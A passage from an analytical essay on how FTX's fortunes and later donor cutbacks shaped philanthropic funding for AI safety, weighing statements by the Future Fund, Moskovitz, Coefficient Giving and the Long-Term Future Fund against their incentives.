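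An accounting expert for the prosecution traced FTX customers' money to investments, property, political donations and charity. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

None of this shows that the staff's reasons were insincere. Beckstead had worried about AI for years before he joined the fund, and much of his case rested on research by people who had no connection with FTX. His reasons help explain why the fund chose AI safety and which projects it preferred, but not why the fund existed.

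The fund's start and end closely matched FTX's fortunes. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in January 2022, the fund opened in February, and its staff resigned in November. In September, Beckstead had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and nobody at the fund announced a lower figure when the grants stopped. Some grantees had to return money because of the bankruptcy.

### What donors and grantmakers said later

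In 2024, Moskovitz also described the earlier years of growth, when money had felt almost infinite and he and his colleagues had assumed that everything else was too. He said he had gone along with the expansion for a long time before the number of causes became too much for him. FTX's arrival had made him think more donors would follow, and its collapse made him worry again about being the only large one. He had reason to stress how overstretched he was, because he was defending the cuts. But he was also admitting that he had misjudged his limits and let others rely on money he later withdrew.

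Open Philanthropy's strategy documents give a different history, in which staff compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Both accounts can be accurate, since staff may have ranked the causes carefully while plentiful money let them fund much further down the list.

Accounts from 2026 point to other limits. In a hiring post, Coefficient Giving's staff called grantmakers the field's bottleneck. They had an interest in making grantmaking jobs sound important, but they also closed a call for proposals, which a team with enough people would have had little reason to do.

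Caleb Parikh had less to gain from flattering his employer when he closed the Long-Term Future Fund that August. He closed it even though AI was progressing very fast.
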